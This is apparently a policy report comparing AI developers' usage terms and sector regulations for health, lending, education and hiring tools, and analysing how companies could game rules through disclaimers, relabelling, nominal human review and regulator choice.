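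In 2025, Anthropic limited its requirements for high-risk uses to "specific consumer-facing use cases". ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Requirements for Medical, Legal, and Financial Advice* (2026), a record on a site that tracks companies' terms, preserves that wording, and Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported the same limit. A software firm that sold a CV screener only to employers could therefore have argued that the requirements didn't apply to it.

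That exemption for business-to-business use ended on 12 November 2026. The requirements now apply to "anyone" who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, and the employment area explicitly includes screening and ranking candidates. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, and *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company considers the duties unchanged. But a firm that relied on the exemption in the 2025 wording must now meet the requirements.

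Under the rules, business customers don't need a reviewer for internal drafting and analysis that isn't the final recommendation, for operations that don't concern a specific individual, or for applying a fixed formula in which the model exercises no judgement. They can also approve some requests without review, such as paying an insurance claim in full. Loan approvals aren't among these exceptions, so a bank needs a reviewer even when Claude recommends approving the loan.

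If Alder's developer adopted either policy, the four products would face these duties:

| Product | Under OpenAI's terms | Under Anthropic's terms | What a regulator may require that neither developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom checker | Appropriate involvement of a licensed professional if the advice requires a licence | Qualified review of each diagnosis or triage recommendation before the patient gets it; disclosure | FDA authorisation |
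| Loan assistant | Human review | Qualified review and disclosure | Specific, accurate reasons for refusal |
| Tutor | Human review if its actions have serious consequences for a pupil | Qualified review and disclosure only for certain assessments, such as those that determine graduation | In the EU, high-risk duties for a wider range of grading from December 2027 |
| CV screener | Human review | Qualified review and disclosure | A yearly bias audit in New York City |

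Anthropic's terms for the symptom checker are stricter than the FDA's rules in one respect. The FDA can authorise software that advises patients directly, but Anthropic's terms would require a clinician to read each diagnosis first. If each review took one minute and the product gave 10,000 diagnoses a day, the company would need about 167 hours of clinicians' time a day, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Few companies could run a cheap symptom checker that way. Companies would probably limit theirs to general information, which doesn't need review, or buy a different model.

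Anthropic's terms are looser than the EU's draft guidelines for the tutor, because the terms don't cover ordinary marks. A bank could satisfy either developer's terms by having a loan officer review every refusal, yet still break US law by giving applicants the wrong reasons. So the review clauses set a common minimum for all sectors. Meeting them doesn't satisfy the strictest regulator's rule, and may not satisfy the rule of the company's own regulator.

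Anthropic also has a newer rule for hardware, which does require a technical control. If Claude's outputs can move machinery or give someone a drug without human approval, the customer must have a qualified person able to stop the equipment. The equipment must also enforce limits on force, speed or dose independently of the model. UpDoc's separation of conversation from dosing follows a similar principle. Anthropic applies the same rule to insulin pumps, warehouse robots and factory presses, and it comes closer than human review to what a device engineer would recognise as a strict rule.

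### Licensed advice

Rules on professional advice predate the recent publicity about them. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes how OpenAI divided its policy into separate lists in January 2024. The list for software firms barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the firm disclosed the use of AI. In October 2025 OpenAI extended a version of this rule to all its products. The new clause covered any advice that requires a licence, but called only for "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional and dropped the disclosure requirement.

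The November 2026 version of OpenAI's policy is aimed at people who build or offer tools that advise others, so someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash isn't breaking it. OpenAI also added a ban on stating or implying that an AI holds professional credentials.

A health law may have prompted that addition. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note on the 2025 changes, describes a California statute that bars developers and deployers from implying that an AI has a medical licence. The statute has been in force since January 2026. OpenAI's clause covers every profession, so if the statute was the source, OpenAI extended a health rule to law and finance. But OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions only clarified requirements for high-stakes uses, so the only evidence for the connection is the timing and the similar content.

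Anthropic's terms seem stricter than another California law. Under that law, a health provider that sends patients AI-generated clinical information must normally include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, but it can skip both if a licensed professional has read and approved the message. Anthropic requires both professional review and disclosure for medical advice.

Other states have been stricter about therapy. Baker Donelson reports that Illinois prohibits therapy through AI unless a licensed professional delivers it, and that Nevada and Utah have also banned or tightly restricted AI therapy. Neither developer has applied the Illinois rule to all professional advice, and both still allow an AI tool to draft the advice if a professional is involved.

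### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Other large developers have not adopted the same clauses. In December 2024, Google revised its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI to clarify that customers may automate decisions in high-risk domains if a human supervises. The policy requires supervision only where a decision could materially harm someone's rights, and its examples include employment, healthcare and finance but not education. That version had no specific clause on emotion inference, although it restricted the use of biometric data without legally required consent.

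A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* set a stricter rule on facial recognition for police in the United States than for police elsewhere. It barred US police departments from using the service for facial recognition, while the ban for police elsewhere covered only real-time recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings.

Meta's policy for Llama 4, the open models it released in 2025, prohibits unlicensed professional practice and unlawful discrimination in employment and credit. It has no general requirement for human review and no clause specifically about emotions. Meta would also struggle to enforce such rules, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without contacting Meta again.

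In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity. The paper focused mainly on academic research rather than the four sectors, but the terms should have been more alike if all the developers had adopted the strictest available rule.

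### Do the terms change what the model does?

After OpenAI revised its policy in October 2025, social media posts claimed that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite* reports that OpenAI's executives denied any change in the model's behaviour, and that journalists' tests supported them. Baker Donelson also expected the tools to work as before, and thought the revision was meant to limit OpenAI's liability.

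OpenAI's services agreement supports that interpretation. It makes a business customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what the customer's own users do. A bank that lets an OpenAI model refuse loans without review breaks its contract and risks a discrimination claim. OpenAI can cite the clause, but the model still answers such requests. The clause also doesn't bind OpenAI's own products in the same way. In the tests described earlier, ChatGPT Health gave triage recommendations that no clinician had checked.

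Evidence on refusals is indirect. OpenAI's staff showed GPT-4o reading the mood in a presenter's face at its launch in May 2024, so inability doesn't explain the later ban. In the fairness experiments, GPT and Claude models scored thousands of job and loan applications. The applicants were invented, so the researchers may not have broken any rule, but the models evidently don't refuse such work by default. Researchers could test refusals directly by giving each model the same voice recordings, describing the speaker as an employee, a customer or a patient, and counting the refusals. If Claude refused for employees and customers but an OpenAI model refused only for employees, the companies' policies would be affecting the models' behaviour.

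The terms could still matter if developers enforce them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation and can now act if it suspects one. It can warn customers or limit or end their access. The change gives Anthropic more power, but doesn't show how often the company uses that power against lenders or employers.

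Anthropic can measure some violations of its rules. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, of 250,000 conversations Anthropic analysed from one week, about 0.002% involved requests that broke its election rules. Anthropic has published no comparable figure for hiring, credit or emotion inference, where violations would also be harder to measure. A request for election disinformation is visible in the conversation, but a request to rank 200 CVs looks the same whether or not a recruiter later reads them all. To check compliance with the review clause, the developer would need to inspect the customer's records.

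The terms may have more effect through deployers' own rules. Chen's edit to the software company GitLab's list of prohibited AI uses included a clause on licensed advice almost identical to OpenAI's. The list also bans emotion recognition in words close to Anthropic's 2024 clause, but omits the exceptions. A company that buys from several developers can save itself trouble by combining their restrictions and following the strictest supplier on each point. However, copies can go out of date. Thomson Reuters has published Anthropic's 2023 policy among its third-party restrictions, and that version bans automated credit decisions but doesn't mention emotions.

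### Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion inference

Microsoft's Face service, an older tool for analysing photographs, scored each face for eight emotional states, including anger, contempt and happiness. In June 2022 Microsoft closed this feature to new customers and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. It also withdrew the service's estimates of age and gender and its detection of smiles, hair and makeup.

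Natasha Crampton, then Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that experts didn't agree on what emotions are, and that inferences about emotion from faces might not hold across regions and demographic groups. Those problems apply in every sector, so Microsoft had little reason to keep emotion recognition for shops and remove it for employers. It made an exception for Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people.

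Microsoft's withdrawal came before any EU ban on emotion recognition. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would mainly have required companies to tell people when they were using it, and legislators later added the ban on its use in workplaces and schools. Microsoft may have expected stricter rules, but it went further than the final Act, which still allows smile detection.

Microsoft's removal of emotion scores from its Face service is much stronger evidence that a developer applies one rule everywhere than a usage policy is, because customers lost the feature regardless of what they had promised. But the scores were a separate output that Microsoft could switch off. Alder has no such output, so its developer would have to train the model to refuse or add a filter, and then check that customers couldn't get the same answer by asking whether an employee "seems engaged".

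### California's cars

American car makers spent decades building separate versions for one strict regulator. In 1967, Congress let California keep its own emission limits. In the 1975 model year, a new car could emit 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons per mile in most of the country but only 0.9 in California. Manufacturers certified some cars for California and others for the remaining 49 states, and they didn't offer every engine in both markets.

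Separate versions of cars became less attractive in the early 1990s, when New York, Massachusetts and other northeastern states moved to adopt California's limits, as federal law allows. Car makers faced rules that increasingly differed between states, so they negotiated a national alternative. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that 23 manufacturers and nine northeastern states had joined the program. The manufacturers would sell cleaner cars in the Northeast from the 1999 model year and across the country from 2001. Their new cars had to average 0.075 grams of smog-forming organic gases per mile, about 70% below the comparable federal limit of 0.25.

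Even then, the manufacturers didn't accept all of California's rules nationwide. The national programme left out California's requirement to sell zero-emission cars, which was expensive and hard to meet. In return for the cleaner cars, the participating states agreed not to impose most of California's programme for several years.

The car makers moved to one version after more states had adopted the strict rule and regulators had offered them a deal. The equivalent for Alder would be several sectors asking for the same feature, such as a record of each decision and a way to appeal, which the developer could then build once. A demand from a single sector, like the bank's need for accurate reasons, might be met only in a separate version for as long as California had its own cars. The comparison favors AI developers, though, because car makers had to pass emissions tests before selling a model,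 while developers can adopt a usage-policy clause without passing any test.

### Have the EU's AI rules spread?

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that companies would follow parts of the EU's AI rules outside Europe and that other governments would copy parts of them. They thought large US technology firms with high-risk systems were particularly likely to follow them outside Europe.

The main test of that prediction hasn't happened yet, because the EU's high-risk duties haven't started. Early evidence from the bans partly supports it, since OpenAI and Anthropic have put versions of them into contracts with customers worldwide. But applying a ban worldwide costs a company little when few customers wanted the forbidden use, and Siegmann and Anderljung were mainly interested in duties that require companies to design and test their products differently.

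Some EU duties on general-purpose models may spread beyond Europe more easily, because training a separate model for Europe would be expensive. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting those duties, while Meta refused. The code covers how companies document models and manage their risks, so it doesn't extend one sector's rules, such as those for hospitals, to another, such as banking.

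Governments have copied the EU unevenly. South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026, with extra duties for "high-impact" uses that include healthcare, hiring and loan screening. A Canadian bill with a similar category lapsed in January 2025, and Colorado replaced its version before it took effect.

Companies can also respond to strict rules by withholding a product where they apply, as Meta did with Llama 4. Its licence did not allow individuals or companies based in the EU to use the models, although Europeans could still use products that others built on them. When Meta first held back such models in 2024, it blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its dispute was largely about data protection law. A developer that found the health sector's rule too demanding could use a similar clause to exclude hospitals, and the rule would then not affect what it sold to anyone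 else.

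## Do developers exploit the differences between sectors?

There is little evidence that AI developers deliberately game sector rules. The clearest signs of avoidance come from employers in New York City, who are deployers rather than developers, and the clearest enforcement case, from 2012, concerns a data broker. The evidence on developers mostly covers how their models answer medical questions. It shows that models do things the developers' terms discourage, but not that the developers planned this.

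A company can game a rule in at least four ways. It can disclaim a use it still serves, relabel advice as information or wellness, put a person in charge of a decision in name only, or choose a lenient regulator. Each resembles something companies may lawfully do, so regulators need a way to tell the two apart.

### Narrowing a product or gaming a rule

A company may lawfully escape a rule by giving up the activity the rule covers. Suppose the health company removes diagnosis from its symptom checker and sells what remains as a sleep coach. Device law may no longer apply, which makes sense because the product no longer diagnoses patients. If the company keeps the diagnoses and only changes the name to "wellness companion", it is gaming the rule.

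Both products could carry the statement "This product does not diagnose disease." A regulator can tell them apart by checking whether each product's marketing, design and actual use match that statement.

| What to check | Lawful narrowing | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Adverts show sleep and exercise tips | Adverts ask "Wondering what that pain is?" |
| Design | Alder won't name a likely illness, even if the user keeps asking | Alder names a likely illness and adds a disclaimer |
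| Actual use | Few users get a diagnosis, and the company fixes the failures it finds | Many users come for a diagnosis, and the company knows it |

Marketing is the easiest to check because anyone can read it. To check the design, a regulator could ask the product the same 100 questions before and after it is renamed. If the answers differ only in their disclaimers, the company has renamed the product without changing it. Actual use is the hardest to check because the best record is usually in the company's logs.

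A product that fails this test has a misleading label, but the company may not have meant to mislead. It may have tried to narrow the product and failed, or never looked at how people used it. Proving intent would take further evidence, such as an internal message or continued sales to customers the company knew were using the product in a forbidden way. Regulators can often act without proving intent, but the right remedy may depend on it. A larger fine could stop a developer that is exploiting a gap, but it would do less to change one that can't control its model.

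### Disclaiming a use

The simplest way for developers to exploit these differences is to forbid a use in writing without changing the product. Many general-purpose models come with a warning not to rely on them for clinical decisions, but clinicians do so anyway.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, tested whether instructions could keep a model outside medical device law. They wrote prompts in which a clinician describes a patient, asks for advice, and asks again as the case develops. They gave GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 one or more examples of answers that would not make the software a device under the FDA's guidance. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, they ran every combination of inputs five times and measured how often the answers met the criteria.

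Both models still gave device-like advice in many clinical settings, especially in emergencies. In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, steps a bystander could take. Both also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which requires training. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that it is very hard to limit a language model to one approved use.

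The researchers wrote the prompts, so the study is evidence about how models behave and doesn't show a developer or deployer trying to evade a rule. The researchers sincerely tried to narrow what the models did, and failed. A health company that gave Alder similar instructions could fail the design check while acting in good faith. GPT-4 and Llama-3 are old models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, a developer that knows about these results has less excuse for relying on a written exclusion without testing it.

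Developers can also put disclaimers in the answers themselves, reminding users that an AI's answer doesn't replace professional advice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions and 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and dermatology images, then searched the answers for medical disclaimers. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for language models, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for models that also interpret images.

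Other researchers have found many more warnings in recent models. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* reports that 99% of responses contained a disclaimer or a referral. This measure is broader because it counts advice such as "see a doctor today" even if the model never warns that it could be wrong. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ten models answered questions about low back pain. They gave disclaimers in 207 of 250 answers to written questions (82.8%), but in only 14 of 50 answers about images (28%). Several leading models, including ChatGPT 5 Plus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave disclaimers in most or all of their written answers and in none of their answers about images, though each model answered only five image questions.

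Developers are responsible for this pattern, because they train the models and usually design the chat products, but it doesn't look like an attempt to avoid device law. A developer trying to do that would want a disclaimer in every answer, especially answers about scans, because software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the FDA's decision-support exclusion. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study by Sharma and colleagues, suggested a commercial motive, which is that without warnings people worry less about false advice and use the product more. This is an outsider's opinion, and nobody has shown that developers removed the warnings for this reason.

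If a developer drops the warnings from its model's answers but keeps them in its terms, the product's design matches its stated purpose even less closely. US and EU regulators have both dealt with this kind of mismatch.

### Spokeo's terms of service

Spokeo is a data broker that compiles profiles of millions of people, partly from the internet and social media. In 2012 it agreed to pay $800,000 to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also governs the reports that credit bureaus sell to employers. The FTC alleged that Spokeo had marketed its profiles to recruiters, human resources departments and background screening firms. It said this made Spokeo a consumer reporting agency, which had to check that customers had a permitted purpose and that the information was accurate, and it alleged that Spokeo had done neither.

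Spokeo had tried to disclaim these uses in 2010 by changing its terms of service to state that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers could not use its profiles for purposes covered by the Act. PIRG's *Spokeo to pay $800,000 in FTC settlement*, a post by a consumer advocacy group, points to paragraph 11 of the FTC's complaint, which describes this change. According to the complaint, Spokeo did not cut off existing customers or otherwise make sure they obeyed the new terms. Some of these customers may have joined through a Spokeo page aimed at recruiters.

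Spokeo's founder, Harrison Tang, replied that the company had never intended to operate as a consumer reporting agency and had since changed its website, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Enters Into Consent Order with Spokeo*. The FTC didn't need to disprove this, because its case rested on what Spokeo had sold and to whom. The case settled without a court testing the allegations, and it doesn't establish that Spokeo meant to evade the law.

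Spokeo is a precedent from another industry, and it was closer to a developer than to an employer because it supplied information that others used to make decisions. The Act may not apply to Alder's developer, since renting out a model isn't the same as compiling files on consumers. But a regulator could use the same kind of evidence. If the developer's terms forbid using Alder for hiring while its sales staff pitch it to recruiters, the terms are weak evidence of what Alder is for. The developer would also need to deal with its existing recruiter customers, as well as warn new ones.

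The $800,000 penalty in the Spokeo settlement would hardly worry a large AI developer. But the settlement also imposed record-keeping and monitoring, and exposed Spokeo to much higher fines if it broke the order.

### Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems similarly treats high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose unless the provider consistently excludes them. Under the draft, banning a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider promotes that use elsewhere.

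The paragraph covers the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation. Limits on use must be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". For example, suppose the terms for Alder's general assistant forbid hiring uses, but Alder's website includes a sample prompt for ranking ten CVs. The prompt would undermine the exclusion, and the assistant could be high-risk.

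Read literally, paragraph 12 would also affect companies that are open about high-risk uses. Anthropic's usage policy allows customers to screen job candidates if a qualified person reviews the recommendations. A general assistant sold on those terms could count as high-risk in the EU because the policy limits that use without excluding it. This gives developers a reason to replace such conditions with a ban before the high-risk duties start in December 2027. If they do, regulators should check whether the companies also stop selling to recruiters.

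The draft is better at catching careless gaming than careful gaming. Its test depends mainly on what the provider says, and the provider makes the first assessment of its own system, under the supervision of national authorities. A developer could remove every mention of recruiters from its materials, keep the same product, and let customers discover the recruiting use themselves. A customer who then turned the assistant into a CV screener could become the provider and take on the provider's duties. US device law goes further because the FDA can consider what a company knows about how people actually use its product.

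The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and extended the consultation to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The Commission apparently had not adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version wouldn't bind the courts, but national authorities will probably start from it, so a company that departs from it would need a well-documented reason.

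### Relabelling advice as information or wellness

A company can also change what it calls the output. Alder might call its symptom checker's advice on what to do about chest pain "insights" or "education."

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA deals with this by asking how directive an output is. According to a summary by the law firm Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an answer may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend", "should" and "consider". "Chest pain has many causes" is general information. "At your age, pain like this with sweating is often a heart attack, and people who have it call an ambulance" tells the user what to do without using any of those three words.

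Hall Render reports that, in the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such an answer less directive. That view is sound, because a patient who reads "double your dose tonight, and talk to your doctor" may well take the double dose before calling the doctor.

The FDA has not turned this into a rule, but Crowell & Moring takes the paper as a sign that the FDA will judge products by their substance and context, not their labels. The firm advises companies that have concluded the FDA does not regulate their generative tools to reconsider, including companies that present health information for patients as educational.

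The FDA's 2026 wellness guidance gives more weight to wording. Mondaq's *FDA Relaxes Restrictions Over Wearables and AI Decision-Making Tools* explains that products covered by the guidance may, under several conditions, notify users that seeing a doctor could help. The notification must not, for example, name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

Suppose a watch detects an irregular pulse. The message "You may have atrial fibrillation" would break those conditions, while "it may help to see a doctor" could meet them. The second message gives the user less information, so a company that chooses it has narrowed the product rather than just relabelled it, even though the sensor and software behind the two messages could be identical.

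That is harder to do with a chatbot. A user who reads that it may help to see a doctor can ask "What do you think it is?" If Alder answers "atrial fibrillation", the company has only delayed the diagnosis by one question. A regulator would need to test whole conversations, as the FDA is considering, and not only the first answer.

ChatGPT Health is the closest thing to a real case involving an AI developer. OpenAI launched it in January 2026, saying it was meant to support medical care and not for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care. They consider it an unregulated medical device without real safeguards against such use, and want the FDA to intervene. Martin was a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center and Peile a Harvard law student, so this is a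 legal argument, not a regulator's finding.

OpenAI both develops and deploys this product, so it can't blame a customer for the design. The design check gives Martin and Peile some support, because ChatGPT Health gave advice on how urgently to seek care in the triage tests described earlier, though the researchers had required it to choose an answer. There is less public evidence on actual use because OpenAI holds the records.

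None of this shows that OpenAI chose its wording to evade device law. As Covington points out, the FDA has not said which generative functions count as devices, and accepts that some or all of those now in health care may not be the focus of its device oversight. A company can take advantage of that uncertainty, but it is hard to accuse it of evading a rule that the FDA hasn't set. The case for evasion would be stronger if the FDA said that conversational triage was a device function and OpenAI responded by changing only how it described its product.

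### Adding a nominal human decision-maker

Some rules apply only when software has enough influence on a decision. An employer can avoid them by having a recruiter make the decision, or by saying that a recruiter makes it.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, depending on how the employer uses them. Its implementing rules cover an employer that relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers using identical software could therefore have different duties.

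Suppose an employer gives Alder's score a weight of 40%, an interview 30% and experience 30%. The law applies because the score outweighs each of the others. The employer then changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, and claims that the law no longer applies. But if recruiters still interview only the applicants with the highest scores from Alder, its score still determines who gets an interview.

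Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They acted as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
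|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, or may have sent applicants a notice by email. Others may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover their software. Outsiders can't tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them and don't have to publish that decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer has complied.

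When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Those answers could reflect honest judgements, gaming or both. One employer used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which is lawful narrowing because it actually changed where it used the tools.

There is stronger evidence that some employers knowingly withheld results. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law and then declined to publish them. Employers that pay for an audit presumably suspect that the law applies. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that took down an audit showing impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, although the employer may have stopped using the software.

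The published results also look selective. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. Breaking Local Law 144 can cost up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case.

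All of these actors are deployers. The law places duties on employers and employment agencies, but not on the companies that build the software. Withholding an audit is also ordinary non-compliance, which is different from using a nominal reviewer to game the human-review test. So the study shows that employers had the opportunity and a motive to do this, but not how many did. Its sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or shops.

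More audits appeared later, but the total stayed small. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public audit reports by early November 2024.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

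Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 were about the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review left out employers that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply to them. The review is therefore better evidence of weak enforcement than of gaming, and it doesn't establish anyone's intent.

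The department relied mainly on complaints, but an applicant would have had trouble making one. The state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 line, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants also rarely know whether software ranked their application or how much weight the ranking had. The chance of being caught is therefore probably low, and the break-even calculation for gaming depends heavily on that chance.

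The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it accepted included better handling of complaints and closer review of bias audits. But it declined to look into why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. An employer may now face more questions if it publishes a poor audit, but possibly not if it claims a human makes the decisions.

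An inspector could test that claim fairly easily. A recruiter who approves 200 of Alder's rankings in ten minutes spends three seconds on each, which is too little time to review them. The share of recommendations that the recruiter changes is a less useful measure, because a careful recruiter may agree with a good tool. A better test would be to add a few plainly wrong rankings and see whether the recruiter corrects them. If Alder's developer itself sells the screener, it may already have the approval times, and would find it hard to claim it didn't know that rankings were going unreviewed.

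### Choosing a lenient regulator

Companies can also benefit when some regulators apply the same rule more strictly than others. The best measurement comes from banking, where *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2014) compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same US banks.

State and federal examiners take turns examining each state-chartered bank, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. The study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with assets below $10 billion, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. The law fixed the rotation, so a bank couldn't arrange for the gentler examiner to visit in a bad year. The researchers could therefore attribute differences in ratings to the examiners rather than to the banks' timing.

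*Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners offset some of these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Their leniency seems to have done harm, because banks whose state examiners were relatively lenient were more likely to get into severe distress later. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues traced the gap to how much each regulator cared about the local economy, and to differences in staff and money. They found no evidence that corruption explained it, or that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

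These examiners reached different verdicts on the same banks under the same rules. That is closer to a true contradiction than any of the differences between Alder's regulators, who mostly apply different laws. The banks couldn't choose their examiner, so this isn't evidence of gaming, but it shows what they could gain if they had the choice. To use invented figures, if federal examiners downgraded 8% of banks and state examiners 4%, a bank that alternated between them would face an average downgrade risk of 6% per examination. If it could always choose the state examiner, it would cut that risk by a third without improving its loans.

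Banks do have some choice earlier on, when they pick a charter, because a bank with a national charter answers to the OCC alone. AI developers may get a similar choice in the EU. The Commission's AI Office would normally supervise the tutor if Alder's developer sold it, while a national authority would generally supervise it if an independent software firm built it. Handing the product to a firm that really runs it would be an ordinary business decision, but using a firm that is independent only on paper would be gaming the rules. Nobody can yet say which supervisor would be more lenient, because the high-risk duties haven't taken effect.

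Choosing a regulator in a different sector is harder, because each regulator's powers depend on what the product does. The health company can't ask a bank supervisor to approve its symptom checker. It could offer the same chatbot to schools as "health education" and hope to face guidance instead of device law. But if pupils used it to find out what was wrong with them, the FDA could still treat it as a medical device despite the new label.

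## What changes when regulators share one assessment?

A company that moves a product from one regulator to another gains most when the two don't compare what they know. Governments can reduce that gain by putting several products under one supervisor, as the EU has tried since August 2026; by keeping one file of facts about the underlying model, as the FDA has suggested for medical devices; or by getting separate regulators to cooperate, as the UK has done for several years. The EU's arrangement is too new to have a record and the FDA's is only an idea, so the evidence on both is limited to legal texts and proposals. Measurements of the effects of divided regulation come from other industries.

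### One supervisor in the EU

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and now also supervises some of the products built on them. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates its power over products to 2 August 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the AI Office sole supervision of products whose provider also developed the underlying model. This also applies when the provider and the model's developer are separate companies in the same undertaking, roughly the same corporate group. Alder's developer therefore can't avoid the AI Office by moving its CV screener into a subsidiary.

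National authorities keep control of several kinds of system, even when one company made both the model and the product:

- systems related to products under listed EU product laws, including medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities or financial institutions
- systems used in the administration of justice

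According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), national authorities keep responsibility, especially in sectors that already have their own supervision.

The regulation's finance exception covers systems "provided by" financial institutions. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by a Slovenian regulator, describes it more broadly as covering systems "used by" those institutions, which would remove the loan assistant from the AI Office's supervision whenever a bank used it. Under the regulation's wording, if Alder's developer sells the loan assistant to a bank, the developer is the provider, so the AI Office supervises the developer. The exception matters mainly for a bank, or a group that includes one, that trains its own general-purpose model.

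The bank still answers to its usual supervisor for how it uses the loan assistant, because the AI Office has power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the national authority for a medical device is the one that already oversees such devices, and for a bank's lending systems it is the financial supervisor. A member state can choose a different authority in either case if it ensures coordination.

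The table shows who would enforce the AI Act for each product, assuming the symptom checker is a medical device and the other three are high-risk.

| Product | Alder's developer sells it | An independent firm sells it |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom checker | National medical device authority | National medical device authority |
| Loan assistant | AI Office for the developer; financial supervisor for the bank | National authority for the software firm; financial supervisor for the bank |
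| Tutor | AI Office for the developer; national authority for the school | National authorities for both |
| CV screener | AI Office for the developer; national authority for the employer | National authorities for both |

In every case the AI Office also supervises the Alder model itself. How the developer labels a product can still change who supervises that product. If the developer sold its symptom checker as a wellness product and device law no longer applied, supervision would move from the device authority to the AI Office.

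An AI model with a single supervisor can still receive different verdicts. The AI Office enforces only the AI Act, while other authorities and courts enforce device, data protection and discrimination law. The AI Office could also apply the full high-risk rules to the CV screener but not to a tutor that only gives feedback.

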